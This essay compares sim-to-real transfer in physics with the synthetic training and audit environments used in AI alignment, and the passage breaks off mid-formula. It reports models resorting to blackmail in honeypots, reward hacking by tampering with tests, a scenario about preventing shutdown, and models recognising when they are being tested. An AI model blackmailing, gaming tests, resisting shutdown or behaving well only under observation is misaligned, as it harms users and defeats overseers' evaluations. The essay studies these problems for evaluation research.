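# What sim-to-real transfer in the physical sciences teaches about training AI on synthetic environments

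## Training on simulations in physics and on synthetic environments in AI alignment

Sim-to-real transfer means training a model on simulated data and then using it on real data. The term is most common in robotics, but cosmologists, particle physicists and climate scientists do it too, and they have a good deal of experience with how it fails.

AI developers now do something similar with language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They place a model in invented situations to train it to behave well and to check whether it does. A situation might include a fictional company with fictional email, tools that have no effect outside the simulation, and a user played by another language model. The developers then release the model to real people. This work is part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend.

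The source domain is the data a model is trained on, and the target domain is the data it is used on. A mismatch is any difference between the two that could change the model's errors or behaviour.

### Why physical scientists train on simulations

A model that learns from examples needs the correct answer for each one. In much of physics, nobody can supply those answers for real data, because finding them is the purpose of the measurement. Simulated data comes with the answers, because the program sets them when it generates the data.

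A galaxy cluster contains hundreds to thousands of galaxies and hot gas, all inside a halo of dark matter. Cosmologists want to know clusters' masses because the number of clusters at each mass depends on the basic parameters of the universe, but no observation gives the masses definitively. Estimates based on X-rays from the gas have little scatter but are probably biased. Estimates based on weak lensing, the slight distortion of background galaxies by the cluster's gravity, have little bias but a lot of scatter. Ntampaka, Ćiprijanović and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Adaptable*, therefore took their mass labels from Magneticum, a simulation of a large volume of the universe. They selected its 1,148 heaviest clusters and made a mock X-ray observation of each, using an idealised telescope with no background noise and perfect sharpness.

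Magneticum cannot resolve single stars or the surroundings of a black hole, so it uses approximate recipes for them, known as subgrid physics. Other groups use different recipes. In IllustrisTNG, another simulation, slowly feeding black holes drive pulsed winds into the gas, while in Magneticum they heat it continuously. Ntampaka and colleagues found that a plain neural network improved mass estimates by 17% on Magneticum data but did 40% worse on IllustrisTNG clusters. They call this overspecialisation. Testing a model on held-out examples from its own simulation reveals ordinary overfitting, but an overspecialised model passes these tests and fails only on data from elsewhere.

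In particle physics, the unknown is usually what kind of particle left a given trace. The tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron, decays about 65% of the time into hadrons (particles made of quarks) and neutrinos. The debris looks much like a jet, the spray from a single quark or gluon, and jets are vastly more common. To tell them apart, the CMS Collaboration (2025), which runs one of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, trained a network on about 100 million simulated candidates in *Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation*. Event generators draw the outcome of a collision from theory, a program called GEANT4 follows the particles through a model of the detector, and the software that reconstructs real collisions then reconstructs the simulated ones. The physicists label a candidate as a tau, electron or muon if it lies close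 to one that the generator produced, and as a jet otherwise. Real collisions come with no such record. The simulation also has known flaws, and the collaboration dropped the absolute coordinates of a track's closest approach from the inputs because the simulation modelled them badly.

Climate scientists train on simulations for the simpler reason that they have no observations of future years such as 2098. In *Transferring climate change physical knowledge*, Immorlano, Eyring and colleagues (2025) trained 66 networks to predict regional temperature from greenhouse forcing, one for each pairing of 22 Earth system models with three emissions scenarios. Most of the uncertainty in such models comes from small, fast processes such as clouds, convection and ocean turbulence. As a result, the latest generation of models gives values from 1.8 to 5.6 °C for the eventual warming from a doubling of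 carbon dioxide. That spread gives a rough idea of how wrong any one model could be, though the true value may lie outside it.

Even where observations exist, there may be too few of them. *Seasonal Arctic sea ice forecasting with probabilistic deep learning* describes IceNet, a sea-ice forecaster trained on 2,220 years of simulated climate because only 41 years of measurements were available.

### What alignment training uses instead

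Developers of language models use artificial settings for different reasons. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) list cost, safety and privacy, and add that nobody can rerun a real situation. The situations that matter most for alignment, such as opportunities for blackmail, are also rare, so developers can't wait for a model to encounter many real ones.

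A synthetic environment is an artificial setting (scenario, tools, files, simulated users) in which a developer trains or tests a model. One kind is the honeypot, which offers the model an apparent chance to misbehave. In a well-known example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the model handles a company's email and reads that a man there is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, resorted to blackmail. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that a model that takes the bait gives evidence of misalignment, but one that refrains gives no evidence against it. This limitation has no parallel in the cluster work.

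Reinforcement-learning environments are used mainly for training. The model acts, the environment responds, the model receives a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Ordinary code with fixed rules may simulate the tools and users, or another neural network may generate their responses. Li and colleagues call the first kind of environment symbolic and the second neural. Symbolic environments are more reliable, but neural environments can produce unlimited scenarios.

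The remaining kind, synthetic document finetuning, involves no interaction. A language model writes many articles, reports or stories that all take certain facts for granted, and the developer trains the target model on them as if they were ordinary text. The target model then uses those facts much as it uses what it learned in its original training.

Anthropic has used all three, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch that resulted. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chat with a user, without tools. In the blackmail test, the model acted as an agent, a system that carries out a task by calling tools in sequence. The researchers concluded that this gap in training coverage was largely responsible for the model's behaviour in the test.

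The researchers first trained the model on thousands of machine-written honeypots much like the test, keeping only transcripts in which the model behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypot tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts with better ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, but training so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit, which looks a lot like overspecialisation. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though these texts had little in common with the test.

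A cosmologist can read the mass directly from the simulation, but whoever writes a honeypot has to judge which actions count as bad, even if that judgement is often easy. The scenario's files also don't contain how the model would act if the stakes were real, which is what the developer most wants to know.

It may also matter whether the model can tell that it is being tested. This recognition, stated or not, is called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models. In all six, the classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance.

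### Kinds of shift

Write $x$ for the data a model receives and $y$ for the quantity of interest. In physics $y$ is a mass, a particle type or a temperature. In alignment it can stand for a fact about the situation that settles the right response, for instance whether a request is harmful, and $x$ is then all the text in front of the model. Each domain has a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

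$$p(x,y) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

A model trained on the source domain $s$ learns approximately $p_s(y\mid x)$, but its users need $p_t(y\mid x)$, the conditional distribution in the target domain $t$. The kinds of shift differ in which factor of the joint distribution $p(x,y)$ changes between the two domains.

**Label shift** means that the quantity of interest occurs with different frequencies while its effect on the data stays the same:

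$$p_s(y)\neq p_t(y),\qquad p_s(x\mid y)=p_t(x\mid y)$$

CMS introduces one deliberately, because it trains on a balanced mix of taus, jets, electrons and muons and real collisions are nothing like balanced. The consequences can be large. Take invented numbers: a candidate has features nine times as likely for a tau as for a jet. With equal numbers of each, the probability of a tau is 90%. With a hundred jets for every tau it is about 8%, from the same features. The fix is simple if the real frequencies are available, since

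$$p_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_s(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}$$

Safety training has the same imbalance. Kutasov and colleagues describe chat environments in which most user messages were harmful requests or attempts to get around the model's rules. Most messages in ordinary use are harmless, so a model that learned to expect harmful messages as often as they appeared in training would refuse too often.

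**Conditional shift** means that the same true value produces different data:

$$p_s(x\mid y)\neq p_t(x\mid y)$$

Two simulated galaxy clusters of equal mass, one from Magneticum and one from IllustrisTNG, have different gas profiles because their black holes heat the gas differently. In alignment, an opportunity to do harm might appear in training as a blunt request from a user, and in deployment as something the model infers from a dozen emails. Reweighting cannot correct for this kind of difference, because the correction requires knowing how $y$ appears in the target domain. Learning that generally takes real examples with right answers, which were missing to begin with.

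There is also **covariate shift**, in which the inputs change and the right answer for a given input does not:

$$p_s(x)\neq p_t(x),\qquad p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x)$$

Future greenhouse forcing will exceed anything in the temperature record, but the physics that turns forcing into warming stays the same. A Hindi request to an agent trained in English is similar if it calls for the same action in either language. The categories overlap because, by Bayes' rule, a change in $p(x)$ alone usually changes $p(x\mid y)$ too, so the Hindi request is also an example of conditional shift. In practice, a useful question is whether the right answer to a given input has changed or the model has seen too few inputs of that kind.

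A **nuisance** is a difference between the domains that carries no information about $y$. If $z$ is such a property of the data, then

$$p_s(z)\neq p_t(z),\qquad p(y\mid z)=p(y)\ \text{in each domain}$$

When proton bunches cross in the collider, many pairs of protons collide at once, an average of 37 in 2018 and 46 in 2022. These extra collisions, called pileup, clutter the data but don't help determine whether a particular candidate is a tau. The CMS Collaboration weights its simulated events so that their pileup matches the recorded data. In alignment, the name a scenario gives the AI is similarly irrelevant, because the right action is the same whatever the name. Yet Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the scenario called it Claude rather than another name. They suspect that under an unfamiliar name, the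 model falls back on how AIs behave in the fiction it was trained on.

### Where the gap opens for an agent

For an agent, $x$ is too coarse a description, because the agent reads, acts, gets a response and receives a score, and each of these can differ from reality. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a decomposition from robotics. They treat the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model with states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and $\psi$ a measure of performance, then the sim-to-real gap is

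$$G(\pi)=\psi_s(\pi)-\psi_r(\pi)$$

with $s$ here for the simulated environment and $r$ for the real one. They trace the gap to four sources.

- **Observation:** the agent reads something different. Real users make typos, write in many languages, and paste in text from bad scans.
- **Action:** the available tools differ. Training offers a tidy set, while a deployed agent may find two tools with the same name.
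- **Transition:** the world responds differently. Simulated tools return clean results at once, and real ones time out or send half a file.
- **Reward:** the score leaves out something that matters in use, such as delay or money.

Their worked example concerns observation, and the data come from Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, who translated the requests in an English benchmark of tool calls into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo. The tools stayed in English. A call counted as correct only if the function name, the parameter names and the values all matched exactly. Liu and colleagues give these error rates:

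| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Although the models have seen little Igbo, they do better in it than in Chinese because the two languages lead to different types of error. Given a Chinese request, a model typically picks the right tool but copies the Chinese word for, say, a city into a field that accepts only English. When Luo and colleagues left those words in English and translated the rest, errors dropped sharply, and some models did as well as on the English original. Models rarely copy Igbo words, so a larger share of failures in Igbo come from misunderstanding the request.

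Some of the increase reflects the strict scoring, since rewording the English requests also raised errors. The English-only rule is a convention, and *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) uses a different one. There, a value that comes from the user must stay in the user's language unless the tool's specification requires another, so the same Chinese word in the same field would be an error in one study and correct in the other.

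In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared all four sources. They altered 199 tool-use tasks in 22 ways, each modelled on a reported software bug or a published failure, and tested 21 models on them. Observation changes lowered every model's score by less than 5 percentage points. Action changes mostly lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, transition changes by about 30 on average and reward changes by about 40. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

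The small observation figure is consistent with the language results, because the observation changes were typos and paraphrases, not translations. In the transition tests, the first tool call always failed. Calls fail far less often on a real network under normal conditions, so the 30-point figure does not predict losses in deployment. "Reward" here means misleading text about a tool's speed or price, such as a name ending in "Fast" on the wrong tool. The agent reads that text, so it could also count as observation. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) sorted failures differently in *ToolRobustBench*. They put tool outputs and observations into one category and found that category the worst. Apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, the models in *AgentRobustBench* had at most 32 billion parameters and were well behind the frontier of late 2026.

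All these studies measure an agent's competence at making tool calls, not its alignment. The four headings still fit a honeypot fairly well. Its emails may be too neat and too relevant (observation), and it may offer only a few tools, one of them conspicuously harmful (action). If the model blackmails someone, nobody calls the police (transition). The score comes from a grader's opinion of the transcript, since there is no actual victim (reward).

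### Predicting a quantity and choosing an action

A physicist's model usually takes in $x$ and returns an estimate of $y$. Even a bad estimate doesn't change the cluster being observed or the next one, so the same archive of observations can be used to check this year's network and next year's.

An agent's input depends on what it has already done. Li and colleagues write its policy as $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$, the probability of action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the history $h_t$ of all observations, actions and rewards up to and including the latest observation. The agent's own actions are part of $h_t$, and they also shape later observations through the environment. Each policy therefore has its own target distribution $p_t(x)$, and training changes the policy. Logs of last year's model with real users show the situations that model's own actions helped produce.

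A small mismatch can grow in this way. When a tool times out, an agent that tries again and one that gives up have different histories from then on. Zhou and colleagues looked at 808 cases in which one small model failed after such errors. In 47% of them, the model made no second call and only wrote text, often advising the user to try again later. In nearly all the rest, it made a wrong call. A training set in which tools always work has no examples of how to respond when one fails.

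The distinction between the two fields is not absolute. NeuralGCM, a learned model of the atmosphere, uses each predicted state as the input for the next step, so its errors can build up as an agent's do. It was trained only on a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather from observations and a forecast model. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reports that when the model was run over warmer seas, its climate drifted slightly with 1 or 2 degrees of added warmth and badly with 4. But NeuralGCM only computes a trajectory, without choosing actions or affecting the real atmosphere. In AI, a language model training on synthetic documents is as passive as a mass estimator, because the text is fixed. Its inputs begin to depend on its own actions when someone gives it tools.

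## Detecting a mismatch between simulated and real data

We can use unlabeled real data to check whether a network's real inputs resemble its simulated ones, though not whether its estimates are correct. To do this, we compare the distribution of simulated inputs, $p_s(x)$, with that of real inputs, $p_t(x)$, without using the labels $y$.

### Comparing two samples

The simplest test compares histograms of a summary of each example, such as the total brightness of a galaxy image, between simulated and real data. The chi-squared statistic divides the squared difference in each bin by the variance expected from chance alone, then adds up the results. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of such methods in physics, points out that the standard version assumes independent bins, which is rarely true. Allowing for correlations requires a covariance matrix,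 which is often hard to estimate. Separate histograms also miss differences in how quantities are related. Simulated and real galaxies could have the same spread of colours and of sizes but differ in which colours go with which sizes.

A domain classifier is a model trained or prompted to tell simulated data from real data, and it can pick up such combinations without anyone naming them in advance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, give the procedure:

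1. Take equal numbers of simulated and real examples and label each by its origin.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the origin.
4. Count the share of the held-out examples that it gets right.
5. Compare that share with what guessing would give.

If both samples come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing. Its accuracy on $n$ held-out examples then roughly follows a normal distribution with mean $1/2$ and variance $1/4n$. Suppose a classifier gets 560 of 1,000 right, with equal numbers from each domain. Then

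$$z=\frac{0.56-0.50}{\sqrt{1/(4\times 1000)}}=\frac{0.06}{0.0158}\approx 3.8$$

Random guessing would score this high less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the simulated and real data almost certainly differ. But $z$ measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the difference. A classifier that got only 51% of 36,000 examples right would also be 3.8 standard deviations above chance.

The method also works on text. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested it on papers from a machine-learning conference, with about 200 held out. It distinguished a set of papers on Bayesian methods from a set on deep learning essentially every time. When both sets were on Bayesian methods, it wrongly detected a difference in 0.2% of trials.

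### Distances between domains

A classifier's accuracy at telling simulated data from real data is a poor guide to how much the two differ. If a simulation gives temperatures to two decimal places and a thermometer gives them to one, with no other difference, a classifier that calls a value real whenever its second decimal is zero will be right 95% of the time. But rounding changes a temperature by only 0.025 degrees on average, which is too little to matter for most purposes.

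The Wasserstein distance measures that movement. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the simulated points to turn them into the real ones:

$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,u)\sim\gamma}\,\lVert x-u\rVert$$

Here $x$ is a simulated point, $u$ a real one, and $\gamma$ a way of pairing them. The calculation takes a lot of computation when each point has many dimensions. A version that needs less, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects the points onto many lines and averages the one-dimensional distances, but it can miss differences that the projections hide.

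Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses similarities instead. Choose a function $k$ that is large for similar points and small for dissimilar ones, and compute

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(u,u')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,u)$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the average similarity among simulated points, plus the average among real points, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. It scales well to many dimensions, but the result depends on the similarity function $k$. If $k$ treats everything within ten degrees as nearly identical, the rounding would barely change the result.

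Neither distance has a ready-made threshold like the classifier's. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024) describes how to get one for particle physics by repeatedly comparing the reference sample with itself and recording how large the statistic gets by chance. Only a value well above that range counts as a mismatch.

*From Simulations to Surveys* (Brauer, Dash and colleagues, 2025) applies several of these distances to 3,232 simulated galaxies and 6,416 real ones. It also reports the AUC of a domain classifier, which is the probability that the classifier correctly ranks a random pair of one simulated and one real example. On the internal features of an ordinary network, the AUC was 1.00, a perfect separation. After training with a distance as a penalty, the AUC fell to about 0.51, and accuracy at sorting real galaxies by shape rose from 46.8% to 87.3%. The gain in accuracy could be measured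 only because volunteers had labelled the real galaxies. It could not have been inferred from the fall in AUC, and in work on cosmic-ray air showers, a successful adaptation left the domains easier to separate.

### Flagging a single observation

One way to check whether a particular map or image is unlike the training data is to use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. If the autoencoder is trained only on simulated examples, it should reconstruct similar inputs about as well as it did in training. An unusually large or small reconstruction error suggests that the input came from a different distribution.

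*FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that includes detecting data that doesn't match the training simulations. Contestants received 25,856 simulated maps of matter across the sky, covering 101 combinations of two cosmological parameters (the density of matter and how strongly it clumps). In the first phase, they estimated those parameters. In the second, the test set mixes ordinary maps with foreign ones, made under different physical assumptions. Contestants see no labelled examples of the foreign maps and must score every map on how foreign it looks. Their result is the average share of foreign maps they catch at false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 5%.

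The organisers tried three simple methods. The first reduces each map to its power spectrum, the strength of the fluctuations at each scale, then fits the two parameters and uses the chi-squared of the best fit as the score. The second does the same with the output of a neural network trained to estimate the parameters. The third is an autoencoder that compresses about 250,000 pixels into eight numbers.

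| Method | Detecting foreign maps | Estimating the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | 0.214 | 4.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.131 | – |
| Neural network | 0.105 | 8.7 |
| Random scores | 0.013 | – |

Higher is better in both columns, and the three rank in opposite orders. The neural network extracts much more information from a map than the other two, but it is the worst at detecting a map that doesn't match the simulations. This is probably because it returns two numbers and the fit has two free parameters, so some combination of parameters will match almost any output. The power spectrum has more numbers than the fit has parameters, so a mismatch can show up as a poor fit.

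The best of these methods detects only about a fifth of the foreign maps at false-alarm rates a scientist would accept. Contestants have probably done better since, but Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) give final results only for the first phase in a November paper with the same main title. They are withholding a new test set until the second phase is complete.

### Testing a simulator through its own inferences

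In simulation-based inference, scientists estimate physical quantities from an observation with a model trained on simulated examples. The result is a posterior, a probability for each possible value of the parameters $\theta$. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) calls a simulator misspecified if no value of $\theta$ makes $p(x\mid\theta)$ equal to the true distribution of the data. The paper measures the gap between simulation and reality as a distance between the true distribution and

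$$p_{\text{sim}}(x)=\int p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ appears in this formula, so label shift alone can make the gap large, even when the simulator is perfect.

A bad posterior can also come from a badly trained network. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) treats this as a separate failure from a wrong simulator, and running the network on fresh simulations helps tell the two apart. If the network can't recover the known parameters of those simulations, the simulator isn't the main problem. The same review describes the posterior predictive check, in which researchers draw parameter values from the posterior, run the simulator on them, and see whether the real observation looks typical of the results.

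Other tests use values computed inside the network. Most of these networks first compress the data into a short summary, and *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) computes the MMD between the summaries of real and simulated data. In an experiment, deliberate errors in the prior, the simulator and the noise all raised the MMD.

Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024), in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, test for many specific kinds of mismatch. They distort the simulated data in different ways, for instance by adding an excess in one bin, and train networks to estimate how much better each distortion explains an observation than the plain simulator does. With a hundred independent tests at the 5% level, at least one false alarm is almost certain. So they run every test on many undistorted simulations, record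 the smallest p-value from each simulation, and compare the smallest p-value from the real data with those values. They demonstrate the method on GW150914, the first gravitational wave detected. The distortion with the strongest result gives some idea of what is wrong, which is an advantage over a single overall test.

Detecting a mismatch depends heavily on the choice of test, as Breitman (2026) shows in *When precise inference is wrong*, a study of radio signals from hydrogen in the early universe. Breitman simulated a future telescope's measurement using a model with two populations of galaxies, then analysed it with an older model that has only one. The older model fitted the data well. A chi-squared test at the 5% level would have rejected it in only 15 of 50 versions of the measurement with different random noise. But its estimate of the galaxies' X-ray output per unit of star formation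 was ten times too high, because its single population had to account for both.

Breitman then split the data into an earlier and a later epoch, $A$ and $B$, and fitted the model to each half and to both together. The statistic, called suspiciousness, is

$$\log S=\langle\log L_A+\log L_B\rangle_{AB}-\langle\log L_A\rangle_{A}-\langle\log L_B\rangle_{B}$$

where $L_A$ is the likelihood of half $A$, and the angle brackets average over the parameter values that the named fit supports. A strongly negative value means that the model fits each half well but needs different parameters to do it. The wrong model scored −7.45, lower than any of 150 noisy measurements analysed with the right model. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, this test flagged the wrong model in 48 of the 50 versions.

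Dividing the data isn't a general solution, since only two of the four ways of dividing it revealed the problem. A wrong model that is flexible enough could also fit every part with the same wrong parameters. On real data, the cause of a conflict can also remain unclear. Breitman found a 5.0-sigma conflict between galaxy counts at two epochs, but doubling the error bars on the earlier epoch reduced it to 2.1 sigma, so either the galaxy model or the error bars could be wrong.

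### Why a detectable difference may be harmless

Return to the classifier with 56% accuracy, and suppose that the data are tau candidates and that all it uses is whether a candidate's debris is narrow or wide. In the simulation, half the candidates are narrow, and in the real data 38% are. Calling narrow candidates simulated and wide ones real gives exactly 56%. Two quite different situations produce these figures (the numbers are invented):

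| | Share of taus | Taus that are narrow | Jets that are narrow | All candidates that are narrow | Chance that a wide candidate is a tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Real data under label shift | 30% | 80% | 20% | 38% | 10% |
| Real data under conditional shift | 50% | 56% | 20% | 38% | 35% |

In the label-shift case, taus are rarer in reality than in the simulation. In the conditional-shift case, they are just as common, but the simulation makes them too narrow. A network trained on the simulation gives a wide candidate a 20% chance of being a tau, which is too high under label shift and too low under conditional shift. Correcting for the wrong kind of shift would therefore make the estimate worse. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart, because its inputs are the same in both and it never receives the labels. Under pure label shift, the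 real sample would have to match a mixture of simulated taus and jets in some proportion, so richer data can sometimes rule it out. Researchers often just assume one kind of shift. Brauer and colleagues, for instance, state that they assume covariate shift.

The difference might also be harmless. If the classifier had picked up on a nuisance such as pileup that the tau network ignored, the classifier would still get 56% and the tau estimates would be fine.

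Akhmetzhanova, Cuesta-Lazaro and Mishra-Sharma (2025), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows*, tested how well the detectability of a mismatch predicts the error it causes. They trained one network to estimate cosmological parameters from maps made by one simulation, Astrid, and another to estimate how probable each map's summary would be under Astrid. Two other simulations, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, stood in for the real universe. As the maps included finer detail, both simulations became easier to tell from Astrid and the parameter estimates got worse, so the detection score was a useful warning. But for maps of gas, the score rated IllustrisTNG as more like Astrid than SIMBA was, even though the parameter estimates for IllustrisTNG were considerably more biased.

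Measuring directly how much a mismatch harms a network's results requires test data with known answers. A team in the weak-lensing contest trained a network on 100,000 approximate maps that took little compute to make, then tested it on the organisers' more detailed maps. According to Dai and colleagues, it scored below −20, compared with 11.66 for the team's best network. The team could measure this only because the detailed maps were also simulated, so the right answers were known.

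### The realism win rate

Alignment researchers face a similar question about their audits. Petri is an automated auditor, a language model that invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools to test how a target model behaves. By default it makes up everything, including the code and the system prompt (the target's standing instructions). If the target can recognise the result as a test, its good behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

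Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measure this with what amounts to a domain classifier. They show a language model, the judge, two transcripts, tell it that one is a test and the other comes from a real user, and ask it to rank them by realism. They repeat this for one audit transcript $e$ against each of $N$ real ones, $d_1,\dots,d_N$. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge makes the wrong choice:

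$$W(e)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{judge ranks } e \text{ as more realistic than } d_j\big]$$

A judge that can't tell the difference gives 50%.

The main experiment concerned reward hacking, which here means tampering with a test instead of fixing the code. In each of five scenarios, the auditor prompted the target to fix a bug and make a failing test pass without changing the test, which contained a condition that no fix could satisfy. Each scenario had ten audits, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. The real transcripts were from 25 of Kissane's own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

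Petri's average win rate was 4.6% with its default set-up and 32.8% when the auditor had a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. In a sample of the judge's written reasoning, complaints that the audit was "too clean" became much rarer with the library. Complaints about inconsistent tool results increased slightly, probably because the auditor had more trouble keeping track of a more complicated environment.

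The judge is right whenever the audit loses, so it identified the test in 95.4% of pairs before and 67.2% after. These rates are roughly comparable to AUCs, so the audits went from 0.95 to 0.67, while the galaxies in the study by Brauer and colleagues went from 1.00 to 0.51. The improvement is large, but the audits are still fairly easy to recognise. The improvement also doesn't extend to every kind of audit. In chats that test for flattery, giving the auditor examples of real user messages barely improved realism.

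The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly, which is only weak evidence that the lack of realism had been harmless. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain whether it is in a test, and most of these audits remained recognisable. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, did so slightly more often in the more realistic audits, but the error bars were wide.

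In a scenario with higher stakes, the target, this time Claude Sonnet 4, learned during a coding job that it was about to be shut down, and it had the chance to prevent this. The reference set was now 30 real transcripts: ten from Claude Code, ten chats with harmful requests, and ten with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. Adding real materials alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the auditor's instructions to make the scenario more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%.

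Kissane and colleagues conclude that the task itself revealed that it was a test. That seems right, but the result is hard to interpret for the same reason as the 56% classifier. Threats of shutdown are presumably far more common in tests than in real use, so a judge that uses this difference will pick the audit every time, even if every file and tool in it is flawless. Better files can't fix this problem, which is label shift. The remedy is to compare audits with real use on similar tasks, as the researchers did with three harmless coding tasks of the sort that real users bring. On those tasks, the real materials consistently improved realism.

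The judge also compared pairs in which both transcripts were real. It still had to choose one as less realistic, and it tended to choose the harmful one, while it rated the Claude Code sessions most realistic. So Sonnet 4.5 treats harmful content as a sign of a test even when the conversation is real. Gemini 3 Pro did this less. A low win rate for a disturbing scenario may therefore reflect the judge's bias more than any flaw in the audit.

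One simpler way to measure realism is to show a model a single transcript and ask how real it looks. When Kissane and colleagues asked for ratings from 0 to 10, the answers clustered around a few values, and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real Claude Code sessions as tests. A judge that is suspicious of everything will rate every transcript low, but in a paired comparison that suspicion applies to both transcripts and largely cancels out. Suspicion of particular content doesn't cancel out, as the harmful chats show.

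The other way is to count how often the target writes that it might be in a test. This measures the target directly instead of relying on a judge, but it misses any suspicion the target doesn't write down. On real harmful requests, Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 wrote down such suspicion only about 1% of the time, even though Sonnet 4.5 as a judge ranked these conversations as the least realistic. By all three measures, the real materials made the reward-hacking audits more realistic. The win rate was the most useful for making gradual improvements, because it varies smoothly.

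Its main weakness is the reference sets. Pairing 50 audits with 25 real sessions gives 1,250 comparisons, but they are far from independent, so the formula for the classifier test would greatly overstate the certainty. All 25 sessions come from one person, and a judge might pick up on that person's habits. Twenty-five examples are also too few to train a classifier on, so the judge works from a prompt and relies on what it already associates with tests. Even a win rate of 50% would only mean that this judge couldn't tell the audits from the real sessions, and a trained classifier or a more capable model might still find differences.

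### What a detection test can justify

A failed test gives a physicist good reason to stop trusting the network's estimates until someone finds the cause. Splitting the data by energy, epoch or instrument can narrow the search. The physicist can then repair the simulation, drop the inputs it models badly, or widen the stated uncertainty. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn against correcting every mismatch automatically, because some are discoveries. In 1998, two teams that set out to measure how fast the universe's expansion was slowing found that it was speeding up. A correction that forced the data to agree with the old model would have hidden that. Passing a test is a much weaker reason to trust the estimates, since a wrong model can produce the right distribution.

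In alignment, a low win rate is a reason to discount good behaviour in an audit. It matters less for bad behaviour, which still counts as evidence, as in a honeypot, although the model might act differently if it believed the setting was real. A high win rate makes it less likely that the model behaved well only because it recognised the audit. However, the rate of misbehaviour in the audit still doesn't estimate the rate with real users, because their requests differ in content and frequency from anything the auditor writes. Estimating that rate would require counting how often the model alters tests when real users have told it not to, and Kissane and colleagues had no such count for comparison.

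## Varying the training simulations and testing on one held out

Physicists train a network on one or more simulators and test it on another, built by a different group with different code, as a stand-in for the real world. Unlike real data, the test simulator's data come with the right answers, so physicists can measure how much a mismatch harms the network's estimates, which they can't learn from comparing inputs.

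The test compares the network's error $E_A$ on new examples from simulator $A$, which it was trained on, with its error $E_B$ on examples from the held-out simulator $B$, without changing the network. Ordinary overfitting to the training examples raises $E_A$, but overspecialisation to simulator $A$ shows only as a gap between $E_A$ and $E_B$. Some of that gap may arise because examples from $B$ are easier or harder for any method, so it helps to run a simple standard method on both simulators for comparison.

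Researchers usually treat the drop from $A$ to $B$ as a lower bound on the risk with real data, because two simulators share simplifications that the real world lacks. Reality may well differ from $A$ more than $B$ does.

### Cluster masses on a second simulator

In the galaxy-cluster study, Ntampaka and colleagues trained on 1,041 Magneticum clusters and tested on 329 from IllustrisTNG, each viewed from up to three directions. They deliberately made the two sets different. The simulations treat black holes differently, the IllustrisTNG images include the response of a real X-ray telescope, Chandra, and the test clusters extend to somewhat lower masses.

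The standard method for comparison is a quantity called $Y_X$, the mass of a cluster's gas multiplied by its temperature. Cluster mass $M$ follows it closely:

$$\log M=\alpha\log Y_X+A$$

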